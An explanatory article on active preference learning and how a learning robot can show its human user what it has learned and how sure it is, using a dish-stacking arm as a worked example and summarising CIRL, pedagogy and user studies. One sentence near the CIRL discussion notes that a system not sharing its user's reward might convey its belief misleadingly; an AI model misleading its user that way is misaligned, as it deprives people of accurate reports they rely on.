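# How a Learning Agent Should Convey Its Learned Preferences and Uncertainty to a Human

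## What does an agent learn when it learns preferences by asking questions?

In active preference learning, a machine learns what a person wants by showing them two or more possible behaviours, asking which they prefer, and using the answer to choose its next question. Roboticists developed much of the method for machines that must suit a particular user, such as an arm that clears a kitchen table or a car that merges into traffic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a closely related method, has become a standard way to train chatbots. People compare two replies, and developers train the model towards the kind of reply people prefer.

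After asking its questions, the machine has a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have. Researchers call this distribution the machine's belief. The person cannot see it, so the machine needs a way to convey what it has learned and how sure it is.

Agents ask questions because people have trouble conveying their preferences in other ways. Few users could write a scoring rule for careful dish-handling, and demonstrating a task is also hard. When Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, asked 15 people to steer a robot arm from a keyboard, many struggled, and a robot that learned from five such demonstrations often did not reach for its target. Participants preferred a system that took one demonstration and then asked 15 comparison questions, but they did not rate it as easier to use, and several complained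 about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

### Trajectories, features and weights

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) uses a robot arm that puts away dishes as its running example. A simplified version of this example is enough to show the whole method.

A *trajectory*, written ξ, is one complete behaviour, which here means one path of the arm from picking up the plates to setting them down. A *feature* is something the robot can measure about a trajectory. The dish robot measures two features, the height h at which it carries the plates and the stacking distance d between the stack and where the plates end up. Together they form a list of numbers, f(ξ) = (h, d). Other experiments use features such as a car's speed, its distance from other vehicles, or how upright a robot holds a cup of coffee.

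The *reward function* turns those measurements into a single score for how well a trajectory matches what the person wants. The usual form is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = θ · f(ξ) = θ_h × h + θ_d × d

The numbers in θ are the *preference weights*. A negative θ_h means that the person prefers the plates to be carried low, and a large θ_d, positive or negative, means that the person cares a lot about where the plates land. Doubling every weight would leave the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so researchers commonly fix the length of θ at 1. The robot can already compute the features of any trajectory, so to learn the person's preferences it only has to learn θ.

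Learning only the weights on a fixed set of features makes the problem small enough to solve with a handful of questions, but it relies on the strong assumption that somebody has already supplied the right features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot arm new to a factory floor, where a worker wants it to attach chair legs. If nobody has programmed a feature for the angle of the leg, no choice of weights can express what the worker wants. Mehta and Losey instead learn the reward with a neural network, which needs no ready-made features.

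A network makes uncertainty much harder to track, because the belief must range over a very large number of parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gets around this by confining the belief to a small subspace of the network's parameters and updating it there after every answer. But these parameters still have no plain meaning to a human observer, unlike a weight on carrying height.

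### How an answer becomes evidence

People make mistakes when they compare, especially when the options are close. The learner therefore needs a model of how a person with given weights would answer. The standard one, known as the Boltzmann or Bradley-Terry model, makes better options exponentially more likely. For a choice between ξ₁ and ξ₂:

P(person picks ξ₁ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))]

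The number β sets how reliably a person picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the higher-scoring one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the formula can also be derived as the distribution that assumes the least about a person, given that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best. The paper also applies the formula to demonstrations, physical corrections and a person's decision to switch the robot off.

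Bayes' rule then turns an answer into a new belief:

new belief in θ ∝ P(answer | θ) × old belief in θ

The agent raises or lowers the probability of each candidate θ according to how well that θ predicted the person's answer. Jeon and colleagues note that if the reward is linear and the person always chooses the option with the higher reward, one comparison cuts the space of possible rewards in half and rules out the half that disagrees with the choice. If the person's choices are noisy, the rewards in that half become less probable but are never ruled out completely.

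The belief is only as accurate as this model of the person. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that people may split evenly between two options either because the options are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Under Bradley-Terry, both cases imply a small difference in reward. The paper also examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of language models, and finds cycles in the preferences (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) too strong to be sampling noise. Assigning each model a single score cannot reproduce these cycles. A learner that relies on Bradley-Terry can therefore become confident in a wrong belief, and more answers of the same kind will not correct it.

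### The dish robot after one question

Suppose that the robot has only four trajectories available, with (h, d) equal to (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Height 0 keeps the plates close to the table and height 1 lifts them high. Stacking distance 0 puts them on the stack, and 1 leaves them away from it. Suppose also that the person's weights must be one of three vectors:

- A = (−0.6, −0.8), a person who wants the plates low and stacked
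- B = (0.6, −0.8), a person who wants them high and stacked
- C = (−0.6, 0.8), a person who wants them low and kept apart

Before any question, the three are equally likely. The robot shows (0,0) and (0,1), two low paths that differ only in where the plates end up. The person prefers (0,0), the path that stacks them.

Take β = 5. The trajectory (0,0) scores 0 under every set of weights, since both of its features are 0. The trajectory (0,1) scores −0.8 under A and B, and +0.8 under C. A person with weights A or B would therefore pick (0,0) with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982, and a person with weights C would do so with probability 1 / (1 + e⁴) = 0.018. Multiplying by the old belief and dividing by the total gives the new one:

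| Weights | Old belief | Reward of (0,1) | Chance of picking (0,0) | Old belief × chance | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | −0.8 | 0.982 | 0.327 | 0.495 |
| B | 0.333 | −0.8 | 0.982 | 0.327 | 0.495 |
| C | 0.333 | +0.8 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.661 | 1 (before rounding) |

The robot is now about 99% sure that the person wants the plates stacked. It has learned almost nothing about height, because A and B differ only in the sign of the height weight and predicted the answer equally well.

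How much the robot infers from an answer depends heavily on β. If the designer had set β to 1, the same answer from the same person would have produced a belief of 0.408, 0.408 and 0.183, which leaves C a real possibility. The confidence a robot might convey to its user therefore depends partly on a setting its designer chose.

In a real system the weights vary continuously, so no table could list them all. The software instead represents the belief with a large sample of plausible weight vectors. The starting belief need not be uniform. Bıyık and colleagues used a single demonstration to set it, and after ten questions their simulated learner was as accurate as a learner that only asked questions was after 30 in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 with a robot arm.

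### Choosing the next question

An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, so the robot needs to choose carefully which trajectories to show. Asking at random will waste much of the user's patience. The usual rule is to pick the question with the largest *information gain*, which is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about θ.

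Entropy, written H, measures that uncertainty in bits. Three equally likely weight vectors have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Since the robot does not yet know the answer q, it averages over the possible answers:

information gain = H(θ) − average over q of H(θ | q)

Under the robot's starting belief, the answer to the stacking question is (0,0) with probability 0.661, which removes 0.52 bits of uncertainty, and (0,1) with probability 0.339, which would have removed 1.33 bits. The average is 0.79 bits, and no other pairing of the four trajectories has a higher average. A question about height alone, for example, would remove 0.66 bits on average. Once the person has answered, asking about stacking again would remove only 0.05 bits on average, while asking about height would remove 0.72, so the robot should ask about height next.

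The same quantity has a second form, which is exactly equal and easier to interpret:

information gain = H(q) − average over θ of H(q | θ)

H(q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's weights, because the person finds the choice hard. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but that the person can give easily. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) illustrates this with Twenty Questions, in which a player must guess a famous person. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is hard to predict, but the question is nearly worthless because knowing who the person is would barely help anyone predict the answer. "Is this person European?" is a better question because it splits the candidates about evenly and has a clear answer.

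The idea goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, but robot learning used a different rule before adopting it. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose each question to remove as much volume as possible from the space of candidate weights. In a driving simulation, their method converged faster than methods that did not actively choose questions. Volume removal favors questions whose answers are all equally likely under the current belief, regardless of why they are equally likely.

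In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a useless question can maximise volume removal. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the two answers are equally likely, and no question can score higher. For a two-way question, volume removal maximises 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. After the dish robot receives its first answer, the useful question about height scores 0.49997, while a pair of identical trajectories scores 0.5. Information gain gives the identical pair exactly zero. The paper argues that volume removal had worked in practice because the numerical search usually got stuck on some other question before it found the useless one.

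The fault also appears in less extreme forms. If a robot's only information is that its user wants a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, it would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions.

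The 2019 paper stated that choosing the best question one at a time, without planning ahead, is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence of questions. The 2020 journal article by Bıyık and colleagues withdrew this claim because information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the mathematical property that such a guarantee needs when each question depends on earlier answers. Robots still choose one question at a time because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general.

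There are other rules for choosing questions. The software library *APReL* (2021) offers five, including one that targets regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. That rule aims to find the best behaviour rather than to determine every weight. To generate the trajectories it compares, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws several weight vectors from the belief, works out the best trajectory for each, and then searches among those trajectories for the most informative pair. The dish robot would then compare (0,0), the best path under A, with (1,0), the best under B, which is the question about height that it needs to ask.

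Information gain remains the usual choice where the reward has few parameters. Zhou and Biyik call it the state of the art there, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use it with the same linear reward and the same choice model to settle features that a person's earlier teaching left unclear. Choudhury and colleagues applied it to language models, having a model propose questions and then selecting among them by information gain. This raised the model's success rate at Twenty Questions by an average of 37 percentage points over simply prompting it to ask. The model's guesses often contradicted answers it had already received, so the method has to filter out the inconsistent ones before using the guesses as the model's belief. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) instead trains language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that asks the most informative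 questions, but the skill did not carry over to kinds of task left out of the training.

### What the person sees

After one question, the dish robot holds three numbers: 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. It is nearly certain about the person's stacking preference but still has to learn their height preference. The person has watched two trajectories and picked one, but can't see any of these numbers.

The next question may make matters worse. To maximize information gain, the robot should ask the person to compare low and high carrying. Two versions of this question have the same information gain. In one, the robot stacks the plates correctly both times, and in the other, it leaves them away from the stack both times. A person who sees the second version could reasonably conclude that the robot has not understood stacking at all. Motivated by this kind of misreading, Habibian and colleagues propose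 that robots sometimes choose questions for what they reveal to the person.

Besides its choice of questions, the agent has two main ways to make its belief visible. It can show its deployment behaviour, meaning what it would do if it stopped learning now and acted on its current belief. Or it can directly report, in numbers, pictures or words, which preference weights it considers likely and how sure it is of them.

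## Why should the human know what the agent believes?

If a person knew that the dish robot had learned their preference about stacking but not about height, they could better choose what to teach it next. They could also judge when to stop teaching and let the robot work alone, and predict what it would do then.

### What one more answer is worth

So far the robot has asked all the questions. But people also teach on their own initiative, for example by demonstrating a task or correcting a mistake. Suppose the person can volunteer one more comparison. They could repeat the stacking lesson to be safe, by comparing (0,0) with (0,1) again, or they could teach height by comparing the low path (0,0) with the high path (1,0).

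The value of each lesson is its information gain, H(q) minus the average of H(q | θ).

For stacking, the chances of picking (0,0) are still 0.982 under A or B and 0.018 under C. The robot now gives A and B together a probability of 0.991, so it expects (0,0) with probability

0.991 × 0.982 + 0.009 × 0.018 = 0.973

For height, the two paths differ in reward by 0.6. With β = 5, people with weights A or C pick the low path with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953, and people with weights B do so with probability 0.047. The robot therefore expects the low path with probability

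0.495 × 0.953 + 0.495 × 0.047 + 0.009 × 0.953 = 0.504

Converting these probabilities into bits gives:

| | Stacking again | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking (0,0) | 0.973 | 0.504 |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 0.178 | 1.000 |
| Uncertainty left if the weights were known | 0.130 | 0.275 |
| Information gain | 0.048 | 0.725 |

An answer about height is therefore worth about 15 times as much as another answer about stacking.

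The difference is even clearer in terms of regret. If the robot had to act now, it would choose (0,0), the path with the highest expected reward. If the person's weights are B, this choice loses 0.6, because a person with those weights prefers the plates high. Averaged over the robot's belief, the expected regret is 0.30. An answer about height would cut it to 0.04, but a second answer about stacking would leave it at 0.30, because the robot would choose (0,0) whichever answer the person gave. Even if the person contradicted their first answer, the robot would return to its starting belief, under which (0,0) is still the best choice.

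### Teaching as a game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) generalizes this dependence on the robot's belief. A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward parameters θ, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without a separate rule requiring it.

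The paper proves that every such game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the past matters only through the current state of the world and the robot's current belief. To follow such a strategy, the human needs to know only θ, the state and the robot's belief. A human who is wrong about that belief may choose the wrong action.

In the paper's example game, the human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

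Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behavior would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. If the robot had known from the start that θ was 0.49, it would have made 50 of each whatever the human did, so the human should have made two staples and kept the extra 0.02. The human's best action therefore depends on what the robot believes, even when the human's preferences are the same.

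Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns where the rewards lie on a grid from one demonstration. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map, while a demonstration designed to teach visited several good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had lower regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally) after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. However, the simulated teacher, unlike real users, knew exactly how the robot would interpret each move.

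### Can people track the belief unaided?

A human who reasons about the robot's belief creates a problem for the robot, which must then reason about the human's estimate of its belief, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, stop this regress with a model of human teaching from cognitive science. They assume that the human chooses actions by the same noisy rule that the dish robot uses to model answers:

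P(human action) ∝ exp(β Q)

Here Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, and it depends on the robot's current belief. The human is *pedagogic* because an action that corrects the robot's belief raises the team's expected reward. The robot is *pragmatic* because it interprets each action as the choice of someone trying to be understood.

In one simulated kitchen, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so she must want soup. A robot misses this if it assumes she thinks it already knows the recipe. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for the standard method. With a much noisier human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

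In the model, the simulated human observes the robot's belief directly. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a real person cannot do this, but they assume that she can compute the belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as random noise in her actions. However, a person who wrongly concludes that the dish robot has not understood stacking will keep teaching stacking, and that error is not random.

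In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue that people may find it difficult or intractable to track an agent's belief throughout an interaction, so they propose that the agent report its current understanding to the human. Their *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) gives this approach its name, and Sanneman's doctoral thesis of the same title (2023) develops it into a framework. In this approach, the human teaches the agent what they want, and the agent explicitly tells the human what it has learned.

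In the framework, the robot has a belief, b_R(θ), and the human has a belief about that belief, b_H(b_R), which is a probability distribution over what the robot might have learned. In the dish example, b_R puts 99% on stacking, so a user who thinks the robot is probably still guessing has an inaccurate b_H, even though they know their own preferences perfectly. Because b_R is usually too complicated to hold in mind, Habibian and colleagues replace it with a short summary, z. They define the human's belief as the probability of each z given the robot's questions so far and the human's earlier answers. The robot has conveyed its belief well if the human gives high probability to the z that correctly describes that belief.

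*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the human can read the robot's belief. Its simulated human keeps 100 guesses about that belief and gives more weight to those that best predict the robot's actions. This method outperformed three earlier algorithms in a cooking game and a grid game. The human's estimate still took about 80 to 260 steps to match the robot's belief, depending on how rational the human was, and it never settled when the human acted nearly at random. A real person would have to track the robot's belief without a computer and, after answering ten or fifteen questions, would have far less evidence, which supports Sanneman and Shah's case for having the agent report back.

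Li and colleagues also found that a human who accurately estimates the robot's belief does not always teach it well. The most rational simulated human (β = 10) had an estimate that matched the robot's belief soonest, but the robot ended up less sure of the true preference than it did with a somewhat noisier human (β = 5). They suggest that highly rational humans take fewer instructive actions.

### What teachers do when they can see the learner's state

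Experiments with people suggest that teachers adapt to whatever they can see of a learner. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by giving it positive or negative feedback. Feedback per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to decline as people got used to the task. In interviews, people said they had realised that their feedback was helping. Many also tried attaching feedback to particular objects. The learning algorithm treated this like any other feedback, and people stopped doing it when it seemed to make no difference. The study had no comparison group, so the evidence that people's picture of the learner affected their teaching rests partly on the interviews.

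In a later experiment, Sophie used its gaze to show when it was unsure what to do. According to the research-summary site CogSci Summaries, people who could see the gaze gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when it was certain. This fits the dish calculation, which favours spending effort where the robot still has something to learn. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) reports that a small physical robot could get help by looking up when someone had placed an object too near or too far away, even though nobody had told the participants what the look meant.

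### Deciding when to stop

Many robots learn first and then work unsupervised, so somebody has to decide when to switch. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) points out that research on CIRL aims to make the robot's values eventually converge on the human's, but provides no way to check whether they have. The paper looks for a short test that a human can give a robot after it has learned.

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) measured how well people judge a learner's progress without such a test. They asked 24 people to teach a humanoid robot simple concepts using coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle on top of a square. The participants decided when to stop teaching.

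When the robot asked no questions, people overestimated how much it had learned, and only six of the 24 taught the concept precisely. When it asked questions, people estimated its accuracy better, though their estimates tended to be too low. They kept teaching after the robot had learned the concept, so the sessions were not significantly shorter even though the robot needed fewer examples. A question shows that the learner is unsure of something, but there is no equally clear sign that it has finished learning. Habibian and colleagues later let people decide when a dish-stacking arm was ready to deploy, to test whether better-chosen questions would help.

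### Predicting what the agent will do

Knowing what the agent believes is useful even to someone who doesn't plan to teach it. If the dish robot started work now, it would carry the plates low, but A and B are tied and only the 0.9% probability on C makes it choose the low path. One answer in favour of carrying plates high would reverse its behaviour. An onlooker who didn't know this might take the low path for a settled habit and leave a row of glasses on the counter. If they knew, they would clear the counter or watch the first few runs.

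These benefits depend on the agent conveying its belief accurately. The robot in a CIRL game has no incentive to mislead the human because they share the same reward, but not every real system will share the human's reward.

### When conveying is not worth the cost

Explanations take time and attention. Experiments in Sanneman's thesis together suggest a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information about an agent's reward function and keeping their workload low. One remedy is to group related features into broader concepts, so that people have less to take in. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use information theory to generate such groupings automatically, aiming for explanations that are informative but not too complex. But the groupings have to suit the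 task and the user, so designing them takes effort too.

Some people would also rather not keep track. If the robot chooses every question well, the human does not need to know its belief to teach it. In the study by Cakmak and colleagues, robots that asked questions learned accurately even though their teachers underestimated them. One participant found constant questioning easy "because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded or sidelined. Choosing between two compromises, two-thirds of participants preferred a robot that asked only when invited over one that decided when to ask.

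Whether explaining the agent's belief is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will act and how much harm its mistakes do. In the dish example, teaching height instead of repeating stacking lowers the expected regret by about 0.27 per load of plates. That reduction may not be worth a minute of explanation for a single load, but it probably is if the robot will clear the table every night. Explaining in advance is also less useful when the user can easily see and undo the robot's mistakes, but watching and correcting the robot won't help if its first mistake breaks the plates.

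## How can the agent show its belief through the behaviour it would carry out?

The dish robot could show its user what it has learned by putting away a load of dishes. The user would see how high it carries the plates and where it puts them. In one experiment by Habibian and colleagues, a robot arm asked eight questions and then carried out the best trajectory it had found. Ten participants rated how well this trajectory matched what they had wanted, and their ratings averaged above 5 on a seven-point scale.

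A single playback doesn't show how sure the robot is. After its first answer, the dish robot would carry the plates low and stack them, which is path (0,0). A robot certain of weights A would do the same. To show its uncertainty as well, the robot has to work out what it would do under each preference it still considers possible.

### From a belief to a behaviour summary

Habibian and colleagues turn the belief into a short description of behaviour as follows:

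1. Draw many weight vectors θ at random from the belief, so that likely weights come up often.
2. For each θ, find the trajectory with the highest reward: ξ_θ = arg max over ξ of θ · f(ξ).
3. Measure the features of all these trajectories, and take their mean and standard deviation:

μ = mean over θ of f(ξ_θ)

σ = standard deviation over θ of f(ξ_θ)

The *behaviour summary* is the pair z = (μ, σ). The mean μ describes the robot's typical behaviour, and the spread σ shows which parts of that behaviour are still uncertain. With two features, the summary has four numbers, however complicated the belief is.

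The dish robot has only three candidate weight vectors, so it can skip the sampling and use the probabilities directly:

| Weights | Belief | Best trajectory | Height | Stacking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.495 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.009 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 |

The mean height is 0.495 and the mean stacking distance is 0.009. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the mean. This gives √(0.495 × 0.505) = 0.500 for height and √(0.0091 × 0.9909) = 0.095 for stacking distance. The summary is approximately μ = (0.50, 0.01) and σ = (0.50, 0.10).

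The small spread for stacking means that the robot would stack the plates under almost every preference it considers likely. The spread for height is as large as it can be, so the user should teach height next. The information-gain calculation led to the same conclusion.

### What the summary loses

The robot would carry plates low under candidate preferences A and C, and high under B. A user who saw only the mean height of 0.50 would picture the robot carrying them at half height, which fits none of the candidates.

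In this example, a statistician could work out the truth from the spread, because a feature that stays between 0 and 1 can have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 only if it is always 0 or 1. Usually the numbers are more ambiguous. Habibian and colleagues illustrate their summary with a mean height of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. Those numbers fit a robot that considers heights of 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, but they also fit, almost exactly, one that considers every height from 0 to 1 equally likely.

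The summary also drops any link between features. Suppose one robot thinks its user is equally likely to want (0,0) or (1,1), while another thinks its user is equally likely to want (1,0) or (0,1). The robots have no option in common, but both have μ = (0.5, 0.5) and σ = (0.5, 0.5). Showing the trajectories avoids both problems, because the viewer sees the actual alternatives.

The summary can mislead in another way, depending on how the robot chooses its actions. Habibian and colleagues describe the spread as variation across runs. That fits a robot that draws new weights from its belief before every load. A dish robot that did this would carry about half its loads high. A robot that chooses the path with the highest expected reward would carry every load low, even though A and B are tied. For that robot, the summary shows well what it has yet to learn but doesn't reliably predict what it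 will do tonight. The robot would do better to show the low path as its current plan and the high path as something it might do after another answer.

### Why show behaviour at all?

The user wants the dishes put away properly, and the weights matter only because they lead to that. It is hard for a person to work out the behaviour from the weights. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) point out in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is even harder when there are many features, or when a feature is difficult to define, such as a driver's aggressiveness. The robot's planner can already work out the behaviour, so the robot may as well show the result.

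Showing behaviour also doesn't require parameters that a person can read. Losey (2025), in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, describes robots whose learned parameters are the weights of a neural network, and argues that they should condense these into feedback that an ordinary user can understand. A planner needs only a score for each trajectory, so a robot with a neural-network reward can sample networks from its belief, plan under each one and show the resulting behaviour. The features in μ and σ don't need to be inputs to the network either. For example, a designer can measure how high the robot carries a plate even if height is not an input to the network.

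A viewer may also notice things that nobody thought to measure. For example, a person watching would see the arm swing the plates over a sleeping cat, which a report on height and stacking distance would leave out.

### Choosing situations that tell preferences apart

In many situations, a robot would behave the same way whatever it had learned. If a shelf hangs just above the table, the dish robot has to carry the plates low under both A and B, so the user learns nothing about its height preference by watching. The robot can save the user's time by picking situations where different preferences lead to visibly different behaviour.

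*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces a way to pick such situations for a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and how much it turns. On an empty road, it holds its lane and speed regardless of how it trades safety against efficiency. When it merges next to another car, it must either speed up and cut in front or slow down and slip in behind, and a passenger can learn much more about its priorities from that choice.

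The method assumes the passenger uses Bayes' rule to infer the car's weights from its driving, much as the dish robot infers its user's weights from answers. It searches 21,216 highway situations for the example that most increases the probability the passenger assigns to the true weights. It repeats this search until it has ten examples or no further example would help.

The algorithm's choice of clips depends on what it assumes about P(example | θ), which is how plausible the passenger would find the driving in a clip if the car had weights θ. A passenger who reasoned perfectly would rule out every θ under which the driving was not exactly optimal. For such a passenger, the algorithm selects just one clip, showing a situation where every other candidate θ would have produced slightly different driving, but a human passenger could not see the differences.

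Huang and colleagues therefore tried models of a less exact viewer, who compares the driving in a clip with the best driving under each θ. In some models, the viewer discards θ if the difference exceeds a threshold, while in others the viewer gradually lowers the probability of θ as the difference grows. Each model measures the difference by reward, by the physical distance between the two paths, or by whether both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front. The two rules are equivalent when the difference is measured by strategy, so there are five distinct models.

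The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched examples selected either for one of these five models or for the perfect reasoner. Then, in six new situations, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer's score was its confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

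Most of the inexact models did little better than the perfect reasoner. The best one discards candidates by physical distance, and its examples led to significantly better scores (p = 0.025). That p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked this model as the best of five using the same data. They then showed 28 more participants eight randomly drawn situations for comparison. The model's examples again led to better scores, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

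Huang and colleagues looked for the reason and found that participants who had seen the car use only one of two strategies tended to think it always would. Someone who had seen the car merge in front, but never behind, did worse on a merge-behind test than someone who had seen no merging at all. They then added examples of the missing strategies and repeated the test with 53 more people across two conditions. With this addition, their best model did better than random situations (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), but random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159).

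Those results give limited support for choosing examples with a human viewer in mind. The participants only had to recognise the car's driving among four options, all in simulation, and the method assumes that viewers already know which features matter. Huang and colleagues also concede that people may not reason only about rewards, but may also copy the behaviour they have seen, or guess the car's strategy first and fill in the details afterwards. In a later journal article, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) proposed a stronger model of how people learn from examples and analysed what happens when the assumed model is wrong.

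The finding about missing strategies also applies to the dish robot. If it showed only the low path, its user would probably conclude that it always carries plates low, so it should show the high path too. But while the car had one fixed reward and merged differently because the traffic was different, the dish robot would carry the same plates across the same table in two ways because it doesn't know which way its user prefers. From the motion alone, the user can't tell whether the robot is unsure about height or has learned that height doesn't matter.

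A short caption would make clear which feature the user should compare. Merker and colleagues add one to their robot's questions. When the robot is unsure how far to stay from a person, it shows two trajectories that differ in that distance, with a caption telling the user to focus on it.

Robots can also express doubt through how they move. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a review of such signals, reports that researchers have studied hesitation most directly. In one line of work, a robot arm imitated how people hesitate when reaching for something another person also wants, which helped the robot and the person settle the conflict without words. The dish robot's user could tell from a pause that the robot is unsure, but not which behaviours it is choosing between.

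### Showing is different from doing

Choosing the situation still leaves the agent acting as it normally would. People who teach by demonstration go further and change what they do.

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Some colours were safe and others lost them points. One group only tried to earn points. The researchers told the other group that someone else would watch their path and apply the lessons from it to a different grid.

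People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour learned the true rewards better from the paths of people who were showing the task than from the paths of people who were only doing it.

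Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher imagines what an observer would infer from each path:

P(teacher shows path | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | path)^α

The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the path that best singles out the right reward. The model also predicted the result of a simpler experiment with another 60 people, in which the demonstrator walked to one of three goals. People took the route that ruled out the other two goals more often if they were trying to show the goal.

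Robots can exaggerate in the same way. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes a method by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa that bends an arm's path to make its target obvious early. An arm reaching for the right-hand of two objects swings further right than it needs to.

Exaggeration helps an agent convey a goal or a reward, but makes it harder to convey how the agent will behave once deployed. A user who saw the dish robot loop back over the stack for emphasis might expect it to do so every night. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because their car always drives as its reward requires, and the algorithm selects only the traffic around it. A robot that exaggerates should tell the user so, or follow the demonstration with an ordinary run.

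### Starting from what the viewer expects

A viewer learns most from a demonstration that differs from what they expected. Lee and colleagues built a method on this idea and illustrate it with a delivery robot for which crossing mud is as bad as taking three extra steps. The robot first takes a two-step detour around a muddy patch, so the viewer learns that mud is worse than two extra steps but not how much worse. It then reaches a patch that would take four extra steps to avoid. The viewer may well expect another detour, but the robot goes straight through, which shows that mud is less bad than four extra steps.

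To find such examples, the method keeps a model of which weights the viewer still considers possible. It samples weights from this model and works out what the viewer would expect the robot to do under each sample. It then compares those expectations with what the robot would really do, and picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights. A more standard method compares the robot's path with versions that differ by one wrong action. One such version might avoid the mud on the way out and cross it on the way back, which no viewer would expect.

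Lee and colleagues tested this with 216 people and analysed results from 212. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid games, then predicted the robot's path in new grids. On hard tests, people who had seen demonstrations chosen with their likely expectations in mind got 44% right, compared with 37% for people who had seen the standard ones. On easy tests, the first group got 83% right, compared with 90% for the second. The overall difference was not significant, and the first group reported more mental effort.

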